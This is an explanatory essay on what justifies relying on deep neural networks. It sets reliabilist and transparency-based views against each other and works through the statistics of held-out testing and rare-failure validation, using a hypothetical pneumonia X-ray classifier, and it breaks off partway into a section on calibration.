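# What would justify relying on a deep neural network: tests, trials, proofs and explanations

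## What it means to call a neural network reliable

A deep neural network is a mathematical model that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Hospitals, laboratories and companies use these networks to detect skin cancer, transcribe speech, steer cars and write text. Their makers can measure how often a network gives the right answer but, unlike the makers of most engineered products, usually cannot say how it arrives at that answer. An engineer, doctor or regulator deciding whether to rely on a network must therefore settle whether a good record is enough or whether somebody also has to explain the network's success. Both "reliable" and "explain" have several meanings in this debate, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

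### How training sets the weights

The units of a network sit in layers. Each unit takes the numbers $x_i$ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero, so the unit's output is $\max(0, \sum_i w_i x_i)$. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer. The values of the weights determine which function from inputs to outputs the whole network computes. In their review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs and wrote that a typical system may have hundreds of millions of them.

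Training turns the knobs. Take a hypothetical network that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Its developers collect, say, 100,000 films that radiologists have labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and start with random weights, so the first outputs are worthless. A computer runs a small batch of films through the network and calculates the error $L$, a number that grows with the distance between the network's scores and the radiologists' labels. For each weight it then works out how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. (A procedure called backpropagation does this for all the weights in one backward sweep through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus.) Every weight moves a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the error,

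$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

and the next batch follows. When the average error stops falling, the developers stop. They then run a held-out test, which measures accuracy on films that they kept apart both from training and from the choice of model. The hypothetical network gets 95% of these right.

No one ever writes down what pneumonia looks like. In older image-recognition systems, engineers designed by hand the features that the program would extract from the pixels. This was hard because images of the same thing can look very different to a program. For example, LeCun and colleagues note that two pictures of a Samoyed in different poses can differ more, pixel by pixel, than pictures of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose. A deep network learns its features during training. Units in the first layer of an image network typically respond to edges,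 those in the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) contrasts the creators of a rule-based program, who fully determine its predictions, with the creators of a machine-learning system, who specify only how it learns to make them. The developers of the X-ray network chose a great deal, including the films, the number of layers and the measure of error. But the rule that leads from pixels to "pneumonia" exists only as the values of the weights, and a reviewer has no written specification to check it against line by line.

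### Three claims that "reliable" can make

Reliability is how often a system gives acceptable outputs in a stated range of conditions. It is relative to a task, those conditions and a tolerance for error, so nobody can test the claim that a network is reliable until someone specifies all three. In practice, people specify them in different ways and so make at least three different claims.

A held-out test bears most directly on average accuracy in the tested setting. Films and correct diagnoses turn up at a given hospital in a certain pattern of probabilities, which statisticians call a distribution. In a survey of the subject, Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define the accuracy of a function $f$ as the probability that it gives the right label $Y$ to a case $X$ drawn from the distribution $P$:

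$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\,f(X)=Y\,].$$

The share of correct answers in the test estimates this number, and so the network's generalisation, meaning its performance on cases its developers did not use in training. But it is an average over every kind of case. Suppose the test contained 2,000 films, 200 of them from patients with pneumonia, and the network missed 40 of those and raised 60 false alarms among the rest. With 100 errors, its accuracy would be 95%. Yet its reports of pneumonia would be right only 160 times in 220, or 73%. A program that labelled every film "no pneumonia" would have an accuracy of 90%.

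A hospital may instead use "reliable" to mean that the network almost never makes a disastrous mistake. Of the 40 patients it missed, most might come back two days later with a worse cough, and one might die. Average accuracy counts each of these misses as one error. If the hospital requires the network to miss a severe pneumonia less than once in 100,000 films, a score of 95% on 2,000 films is very little evidence that it does. Aviation engineers are used to requirements of this form. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

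Rabanser and colleagues study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, and they object that the usual success rates put a harmless formatting error on a level with a deleted file. Their own safety score takes severity into account:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where a violation is a breach of a set constraint and severity runs up to 1. Even this can flatter. An agent that did the worst possible harm in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average and treat any worsening in it as a hard constraint. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same product and adds that severity in such systems is often heavy-tailed, with mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. Under that pattern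 a test of modest size can look reassuring simply because no catastrophe happened to fall within it.

Finally, calling a network "reliable" may mean that its performance holds up when the data change. If the hospital buys a new scanner, or a clinic with much younger patients installs the same network, the films will follow a different distribution from the one in training and testing. Researchers call this distribution shift. It can also happen because the world changes. As the COVID-19 virus mutated, for example, many of its early symptoms stopped being useful for prediction. The network itself can cause a shift, for instance if doctors who have access to it start ordering X-rays for a different group of patients. Performance can also drop in a new setting because the network has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as an annotation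 in the margin of a film.

No network could withstand every change, so this claim needs limits. Grote and colleagues, following earlier work by Freiesleben and Grote, call a network robust if its performance stays relatively stable under reasonable changes to some named condition. The changes that count as reasonable depend on the setting in which the network is used, and the tolerable loss of accuracy depends on how serious its errors would be. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under the altered conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. If the X-ray network's accuracy drops from 95% at the first hospital to 76% at the second, the ratio is 0.8. Testing the network on more films from the first hospital would not have revealed the drop.

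The three claims are largely independent. A network that is right 60% of the time under all conditions is stable but useless, while a very accurate one may make its few errors on the sickest patients. There is some evidence that the properties also improve at different rates in practice. Across 15 models released over about two years, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains on their reliability measures, which cover consistency between runs and well-calibrated confidence as well as robustness. Those were agents built on language models, so the gap may differ in size for a network that classifies images.

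### Opacity

All three claims are about outputs, and an engineer could in principle test each of them without examining the network's internal workings. Examining those workings raises the problem of opacity. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), and later writers on machine learning borrowed his definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter to whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on who the person is and on what counts as relevant. One mathematician may think a step in a proof helps justify the theorem, while another may find it too trivial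 to mention.

Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce. Beisbart and Räz apply the point both to the computations that train a deep network and to those that lead from one input to one output. If the X-ray network has 100 million weights and uses each once per film, a person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need more than three years to follow a single diagnosis.

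Publishing the weights would not help much with this. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Burrell's three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Disclosure and education can address the first two, but the scale remains. Scale is not the only remaining problem, either. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) argues that the opacity Humphreys defined is only a partial cause of what people complain of, and that another cause is the lack of informative higher-level descriptions of what a network does. Humphreys, for a related purpose, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would leave its owner with a mountain of tape and no way to find the temperature or turbulence in it. Similarly, a complete log of the X-ray network's multiplications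 would record every step but contain nothing to connect the steps to lungs.

None of this makes an opaque network unreliable. Humphreys points out that philosophers have long debated a similar question, whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

### Three things an explanation can be about

People who ask for an explainable network want different things explained. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, recommends stating both what one wants to explain and what material the explanation may draw on, which makes such requests much clearer.

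A doctor wants to know why the network labelled a particular X-ray "pneumonia". An explanation of that single output could be a heat map of the regions that most influenced the score, or a description of the smallest change to the X-ray that would have reversed the result.

An engineer may want to know how this network works in general, meaning what its internal parts respond to and how they combine to produce a score. A correct account of this mechanism would also be relevant to films the network has not yet processed.

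A theorist may ask why trained networks generalise at all. Networks often have more weights than training examples, enough to fit every chance detail of the training data. Classical statistical theory gives no assurance that such a model will do well on new cases, yet many do very well. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, look for the reason in the statistical structure of real images, and they distinguish this from explaining a particular network's decisions. The statistical features that make generalisation possible may be too complex to translate into terms that humans recognise, and knowing them would then be of little help to a doctor using the network. They also think it far from obvious that a full set of human-readable explanations would reveal why networks succeed.

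An explanation can draw on facts other than the one it explains. Räz observes that a network's layers and weights may be relevant to a patient even if she cares only about her own diagnosis, because an explanation that uses them may account for that diagnosis better than one that treats the network as a black box.

### That it works and why it works

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel pointed out that people ask "why?" for two different purposes. Sometimes they want an explanation. Someone who asks why the television apparatus on a space probe failed already accepts that it failed and wants to know the cause. At other times they want reasons to believe a claim. If a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and someone replies "why should this be so?", that person does not yet accept the forecast and wants evidence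 for it.

"Why should we rely on this network?" has the same ambiguity. The test on 2,000 films is a reason to believe *that* the network works, at least in the sense of average accuracy at that hospital, but it doesn't explain *why* it works. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, describes this as normal in machine learning, where we do not know why the systems give the outputs they do, or even why they are as accurate as they are. Questions about a single output can be ambiguous in the same way. Someone who asks "Why pneumonia?" may want to know what in the film produced the score, or what grounds there are for thinking the patient is ill. If the network reacted to a hospital's mark in the corner of the film, the mark explains the output but is very poor evidence that the patient is ill.

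Even a perfect record of correct answers does not show how a model produces them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models whose outputs match a phenomenon without error, one through a structure like that of the phenomenon and the other through a quite different structure. They are equally reliable, so counting correct answers could not distinguish them. The same case shows that an explanation can be faithful, meaning true of what the model computes, and still be false of the phenomenon. An accurate account of how the X-ray network reaches its answers describes the network, and it would take further evidence to show that it also describes pneumonia.

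Getting from an explanation to grounds for belief is easier than the reverse, at least in principle. Hempel held that any adequate answer to "why is it so?" is also a potential answer to "what grounds are there for believing it?", because on his theory an explanation shows that the thing was to be expected, given certain circumstances and general laws. Later philosophers found that theory inadequate, but the point has some force here. Someone who could derive the X-ray network's accuracy from facts about its training, its mechanism and the films would have grounds to expect that accuracy, perhaps even at a hospital where nobody had tested it. Very few current explanations come close to allowing such a derivation. A heat map over one film, for example, does not imply that the network's diagnosis of that film is correct or that its next diagnosis will be.

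Knowing why a network behaves as it does is clearly useful for repairing it. Buijsman gives the example of face-recognition systems that worked well on people with light skin and far worse on people with darker skin. Measurement was enough to establish the gap, but developers needed to know its cause before they could tell what to change. The training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data then narrowed the gap considerably. A doctor who only wants to use a network that already works may not need such an explanation. According to computational reliabilism, indicators from outside an algorithm's inner workings can justify belief in its outputs by showing that it is reliable, so she could rely on the network without knowing why it works.

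## Whether a good record can justify reliance without an explanation

People rely every day on processes they cannot explain. Few people could explain how the eyes and brain establish that a door is closed, but hardly anyone would call the belief unjustified for that reason. Process reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The theory fits such cases because it doesn't require the believer to understand the process, or even know that it is reliable.

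The word "tends" matters because a process can also succeed by luck. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) uses Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by accident, but a good cup from a reliable machine raises the probability that the next will be good too. This tendency to succeed justifies reliance, and a record of successes is evidence of it. The tendency need not hold in every setting. Dragonflies find water by the way its surface polarises light, but they also get stuck in pools of oil, which polarises light far more strongly, as Smart, James and colleagues (2020) note in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*.

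Smart and colleagues think that people who use machine learning have mostly adopted reliabilism without saying so. They accept outputs whose origin they cannot inspect, because the outputs are usually right. Similarly, the philosopher Alex John London compares machine learning to drugs that were known to work before anyone knew why.

### Computational reliabilism

Goldman's theory does little to help a hospital choose between two networks. It implies that a doctor who happens to use the reliable one has justified beliefs and that a colleague who uses the other does not, but both may be unable to tell which network is reliable.

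Durán and Formanek, writing about computer simulations, therefore add a requirement to Goldman's rule. They accept that if someone believes a result because a simulation produced it, and the simulation is reliable, the belief is justified. But a researcher who claims that the simulation is reliable must give reasons and be able to defend the methods behind them. A simulation of how neighbourhoods segregate, for example, deserves no trust if the program that was supposed to randomise its starting positions failed to do so. Durán and Formanek look for such reasons in checks of the program against its equations and against the world, in agreement between differently built models, in the history of successful and failed uses, and in expert knowledge. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

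In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends this view to machine learning. He sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator", all external to the calculation that turns an input into an output.

One type is technical performance. For the X-ray network, this includes the 95% score on the held-out test, how the developers collected and labelled the films, and how well the network works with a new scanner. It also includes lessons from earlier failures. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose poorly validated software and cryptic error messages contributed to overdoses. Another type is scientific practice, or the system's connection with established knowledge. A reviewer would ask whether radiologists helped to choose the films, and whether the label "pneumonia" in the training data matches lung specialists' definition of the disease.

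The remaining type is social, and covers replication, criticism and acceptance by the people concerned. Durán's example is a network, discussed by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but the data reflected care that differed from patient to patient, and physicians tend to assume that such predictions presuppose the same care for everybody. A physician who sent asthmatic patients home because of the prediction could have done serious harm, and good technical and scientific indicators had not revealed the problem.

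Durán's main example of accuracy without reliability is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán treats this as 95% accuracy, but strictly it means that the network would rank a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán holds that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of a face, because the network was not based on any theory of crime or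 evidence about its causes, and because developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

The example is persuasive, but it moves computational reliabilism away from Goldman's theory, its starting point. If a network gave true answers most of the time across the appropriate cases, that theory would count the resulting beliefs as justified, whatever the network's links with criminology. Durán could say that the missing links are only a sign that the network's success will not extend beyond those photographs. A large test on fresh photographs could then, in principle, replace the links. Or he could require the links in their own right, in which case a good record is not enough. He seems to lean towards the second option, since he calls systems without such links "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks them unlikely to deserve scientific credit however accurate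 they are.

The X-ray network, which learned from pixels and labels, comes close to fitting that description. Durán accepts that the output of such a system can justify belief once people have assessed it against the wider body of knowledge, but he concedes that much of the reliability then comes from those people. His theory therefore requires more than a good record.

### The case that opacity blocks justification

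Other philosophers think that reliance requires some knowledge of the process itself. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguished three levels of this knowledge. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that a program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a single run, including in the hardware. Scientists who simulate a double pendulum usually lack run transparency, because nobody can follow all the steps, but they know the equations and the method used to approximate the solutions. The developers of the X-ray network are in nearly the opposite position, because they can record a run but cannot state the rules.

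Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, uses these distinctions to argue that no familiar way of justifying reliance fits a deep network. He argues that a test record alone is not enough, because training can produce many networks that score equally well but behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied that a test set includes only a few of them.

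Duede also thinks that networks do not qualify as scientific instruments. Some instruments depend on a physical process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. They could do this because glass and litmus behave the same way each time, within limits established by experience. Other instruments, such as simulations, depend on theory, and scientists trust them because they know which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. According to Duede, a network's output comes from a learned mathematical function rather than a direct physical link with the world, and nobody knows the principles behind that function.

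Duede gives the comparison with the telescope too little credit. A trained network is also a fixed process, and an X-ray film carries a physical trace of the lungs, so testing might establish the network's limits, as it once did for lenses. But someone who has checked a mercury thermometer at 20 and 30 degrees can be fairly confident about its reading at 25, whereas testing a network gives no comparable assurance about inputs close to those tested. As Scorzato (2024) points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, a network can classify one image correctly and mislabel another that looks identical to a human, with a stated confidence above 99%.

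Duede also rejects the comparison with experts. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but this is sound only because somebody has checked the proof. If the X-ray network has reasons for its diagnosis, nobody can check them. Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, and he expects the justification to come from observing networks and experimenting on them, though the methods for doing so are still immature.

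One reply is that people are opaque too. Smart and colleagues recall Feldman's example of an expert birdwatcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher but could not fully describe the mental processes involved. The expert's belief is still justified, unlike that of a novice who guesses the same name. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is a double standard. This is a strong objection to anyone who wants every step of a diagnosis explained, since no radiologist could do that. It is weaker against Duede, because a radiologist can point to a shadow on the film, colleagues can dispute whether it is there, and hospitals have long experience of the mistakes radiologists make. Also, if a hundred hospitals install copies of one network, they will all get the same mistake, which is much less likely with a hundred radiologists.

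Scorzato objects to the idea that statistics alone could establish reliability. Infinitely many models fit any set of data but make different predictions about new cases, so every prediction depends on assumptions as well as data. Correctly predicting the national lottery would not be enough reason to believe a crazy theory. In established sciences, the assumptions are comparatively few and must hold across many fields, so scientists can examine them. The result of training a deep network can depend on small details such as the initial weights. Nobody knows which details matter, so Scorzato counts them all as assumptions. He concludes that assessing a model's reliability requires interpretability, by which he means knowledge of the model's assumptions. He thinks it pointless to ask for every internal step.

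This conclusion is too strong for the narrowest claim of reliability. If the 2,000 test films are a random sample of last year's films at one hospital, the hospital can use the score to estimate the error rate on the rest of that year's films, whatever assumptions are built into the network. Scorzato's argument applies when the hospital wants to rely on the network next year, or another clinic wants to use it. He exempts uses in which someone checks the outputs independently, as when chemists test a network's candidate drugs.

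Maya Krishnan takes a third position in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms. People want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. If a hospital fears that the X-ray network is relying on marks in the margins, it can mask the margins and test again.

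That is good advice once someone suspects the margins, but the suspicion may itself come from trying to interpret the network. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) discusses a network for detecting Covid-19 that DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. Its positive and negative training films came from different collections, and it had learned partly to tell the collections apart, for example by the space above the patient's shoulders. An interpretation method highlighted such irrelevant regions. This led DeGrave and colleagues to make images that paired healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients. The network performed worse on these images, which was stronger evidence than the highlighting.

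### Reliable over which cases?

Whether that Covid network was reliable depends on which films we count. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects every version of reliabilism. Suppose the X-ray network examines a six-year-old's chest film from a portable scanner. It might be right on 95% of all chest films, 80% of children's films and 60% of children's films from portable scanners. All three figures describe the process behind this one diagnosis, and Goldman's definition does not determine which one to use. Almost any network would be unreliable if we counted every possible image, and if we counted only this film, the network's accuracy would be either 100% or 0%.

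In *Over what range should reliabilists measure reliability?* (2024), Buijsman proposed measuring reliability locally, over cases in which the input resembles the actual one and the resulting belief has similar content. For the child, these would be comparable films that the network also labelled "pneumonia". The network's reliability on those films is close to what a doctor would want to know. But someone still has to decide which films are comparable, and the doctor may not know which differences affect the network.

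An example of Vandenburgh's shows that how far a detector can be relied on depends on where it is used. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS, another viral disease, for Covid. This fault hardly matters where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, the detector will often be wrong, and even its correct diagnoses could easily have been wrong, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same result.

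Vandenburgh concludes that trust requires knowledge, which is more than a justified true belief. Someone who glances at a stopped clock showing 8:14, at exactly 8:14, has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't know it. A popular account of what is missing is the safety condition, which says that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Write $w$ for the actual situation and $d(w,w')$ for its distance from a possible alternative $w'$. The belief is safe if it is true in every $w'$ with

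$$d(w,w')<\epsilon$$

in which the person would still hold it. Distance here does not mean a difference in pixels. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, many pixels would have changed, but the situation would have been almost the same.

Safety does not require a network to ignore everything irrelevant. Vandenburgh gives a toy model that must report whether $x$ is 0 or 1 when it receives both $x$ and an irrelevant number $y$, also 0 or 1. It calculates

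$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and reports "1" if $z$ exceeds 0.5. When $x$ and $y$ are both 1, a faithful explanation would list $y$ as a factor. Yet the model never errs, since $z$ is 0 whenever $x$ is 0, and 1 or 1.3 whenever $x$ is 1.

So the argument supports tests under altered conditions more than a general demand for explanations. Its premise that people should act only on what they know is also debatable, because doctors regularly treat patients on the basis of a probability. Even if that premise is rejected, Vandenburgh has shown that a diagnosis can be right by luck when average accuracy is high. Deciding which alternatives are close is difficult in much the same way as deciding which films are comparable.

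### Rare disasters and Durán's replies

Humphreys has objected to reliabilism on the grounds that some errors are too serious to ignore even if they are so rare that they don't change a success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after its first launch in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, had always worked before. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format, but the number was too large to fit.

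Durán replies that a serious error need not end trust in a system, and that the right response depends on the error's source. He would first run the program again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic, and some reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. When surgical masks stop a face-recognition system from working, for example, users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone adapts the system. When the indicator was wrong from the start, as with facial measurements used to predict criminality, users should replace it with a better one. Missing indicators are harder to handle. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán relies on doctors and other experts to question such outputs and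 override them where necessary.

Rerunning the program tells a hospital little about a typical image classifier, which gives the same output every time it receives the same film. The other measures are sensible, but they mostly come after the harm. Durán also maintains that NarxCare was reliable for everyone else. But any system would count as reliable if its defenders could exclude each failure from the range of cases after it happened. His stronger objection is that Humphreys would withdraw trust after a single grave error, a standard few methods could meet.

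Grote and colleagues also object that the indicators presuppose a well-ordered practice, and there are grounds for doubting that machine learning is one. A history of success means little if nobody publishes the failures, and Scorzato expects this bias to be worse in machine learning than in other sciences. He adds that most research on deep networks has used the same few public datasets, so designers may have fitted their networks to the tests. Durán cites reports that many claims for IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best judgement. Durán's general answer is that indicators are provisional and that good practices tend to outlast bad ones. That may well be true over decades, but it is little help to a hospital considering a network released this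 year.

### Reasons for the person who relies

Computational reliabilists usually attribute reliability to the algorithm or to the system around it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the process to assess also includes the person who reads the output. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may take this as beyond doubt, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will look again. The same output is then part of an unreliable process when the novice reads it and a reliable one when the engineer does.

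They also argue that the required success rate rises with the moral stakes. When the robot maps radiation, for example, a false belief about the map could endanger the public and the police officer who uses it. Smart and colleagues go further, saying that some high-stakes decisions need a moral justification, which no success rate can supply. They recommend surrounding the outputs with robust human procedures.

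According to Schmidt and Blatt, the process must be reliable and a responsible user must also have reasons to think it is. Few police officers or patients could assess the technical evidence themselves, so most people need trustworthy institutions to certify the system and the training of its users. The officer has to learn, for instance, that the map detects radiation from solid objects and may fail in a contaminated laboratory. Opacity cannot be bypassed completely, because the certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a record of the main design choices, the problems the developers foresaw and the measures they took.

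Durán's 2025 article does not address these arguments, though it grants that the relevant process includes the social and technical setting in which people use an algorithm. Durán and Formanek had already asked researchers to give reasons for calling a process reliable, so the remaining disagreement is largely about who must have those reasons and how good they must be. A doctor using the X-ray network could have good enough reasons if she had a certificate stating its error rates and the scanners and patient groups it covers, and enough training to notice when a patient falls outside it, though neither would explain a diagnosis. The certifier would have to know enough about how the network was built to anticipate its likely errors, which is more than a test score provides but much less than functional transparency in Creel's sense.

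## Held-out tests and the failure rates they can establish

The error rates on such a certificate would come mostly from held-out tests. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases the network will meet in use, simple mathematics limits how far the measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. A few thousand cases are enough to estimate average accuracy, but a test that could rule out very rare disasters would often have to run for longer than human history.

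### Estimating accuracy

If the hospital draws its test films at random from the kind of films it will keep receiving, each test film has the same chance of a correct diagnosis as a future film. That chance is the network's true accuracy, $p$. The share of correct answers in the test, $\hat p$, will usually differ a little from $p$ by chance, but over many such tests it would average out to $p$.

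The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that limits the effect of luck. For $n$ independent test cases and any margin $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the score is within one percentage point of the truth sets $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and makes the right-hand side equal to 0.05, which gives

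$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400.$$

Hoeffding's margin for the 2,000 films in the X-ray test is three points. This is a worst case over all possible accuracies, and a sharper calculation gives about one point for a network that is right about 95% of the time. The margin is wider for the patients who matter most, those with pneumonia. The network caught 80% of them, but only 200 of the films came from these patients, and Hoeffding's margin for 200 films is almost ten points.

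The inequality does not refer to the network's weights, so it holds for opaque and transparent networks alike. But Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only before anyone draws the sample. If the hospital draws an unusually easy set of films, the score will be too high, and the hospital won't be able to tell from the score alone.

The inequality also assumes that the developers chose the network before they looked at the test films. Suppose they train 1,000 versions, each with a true accuracy of 95% and making unrelated errors, and keep the version that scores best on the 2,000 films. The winner would score about 96.5% by luck alone, but its accuracy on new films would still be 95%. If the developers fix the list of 1,000 candidates in advance, they can allow for this by multiplying the right-hand side of the inequality by 1,000, which widens the margin from three points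 to about five. There is no such easy correction if they look at the films the network got wrong, adjust it and test again, because each new version then depends on the peculiarities of those films. Grote and colleagues conclude that developers can use a test set only once. Each further test therefore needs new films, and the network cannot learn from any film kept for testing.

### Counting clean runs

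A hospital that worries about disasters needs a different calculation. Suppose a network fails with probability $p$ on each case and then gets through $n$ independent cases without a single failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

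So a clean run of $n$ cases shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

The hospital that wanted fewer than one missed severe pneumonia in 100,000 films would therefore need to test the network on 300,000 films without such a miss. If the network missed one, the requirement would rise to about 470,000. The hospital would also need the correct diagnosis for every film. If one reference diagnosis in a thousand were wrong, wrong labels would outnumber real misses by about a hundred to one at the target rate.

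For a system that runs continuously, tests are measured in hours rather than cases. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about one chance in ten of such a failure, and that the system is probably only one of many critical systems on board.

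In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait for a first failure, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. With one copy of the system under test, the average wait would be 1.14 million years. Ten copies would reduce it to about 114,000 years, and ten thousand copies to 114 years.

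Littlewood and Strigini preferred to calculate what someone should believe after watching software run for $t_0$ hours without failure. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of another $t$ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of 1,000 more. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. An observer with good prior reasons for confidence may claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons rather than on the test. For example, someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million before testing starts.

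### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers can test a beam by overloading it, and a beam that survives twice its normal load will probably survive the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually has no such stress factor, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs that are hard to spot. Nobody knows what it would mean to overload the X-ray network either.

Another method is to extrapolate from debugging. Programmers record how the failure rate falls as they remove faults, then fit a curve to predict the rate they will eventually reach. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.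 Neural networks are even less suited to this method. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, which only another long run without failures would rule out. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so any run before retraining tested a different network.

Developers can also build several systems separately and let them check one another. If two networks each missed one severe pneumonia in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would miss the same case only once in a million. But in experiments with separately written programs, the gain was much smaller than independence would imply. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. For instance, both networks are likely to miss a faint shadow behind the heart.

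Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 1.32 years. The X-ray network nearly fits this exception, because a computer can process stored films far faster than a hospital produces them, but the supply of films with trustworthy diagnoses limits how many tests can be run.

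Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found a similar change in software generally. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of judging each answer could be trusted. They still thought their basic message was valid, but they objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, because how much a test can establish depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

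### Confidence in a particular output

An average error rate does not help a doctor to decide which diagnoses to double-check. Many networks therefore attach a probability to each output, and a network is calibrated if these probabilities match what happens. Of all the films to which it gives a 90% chance of pneumonia, 90% should show pneumonia. Testers sort $N$ test cases into bins by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy,

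$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

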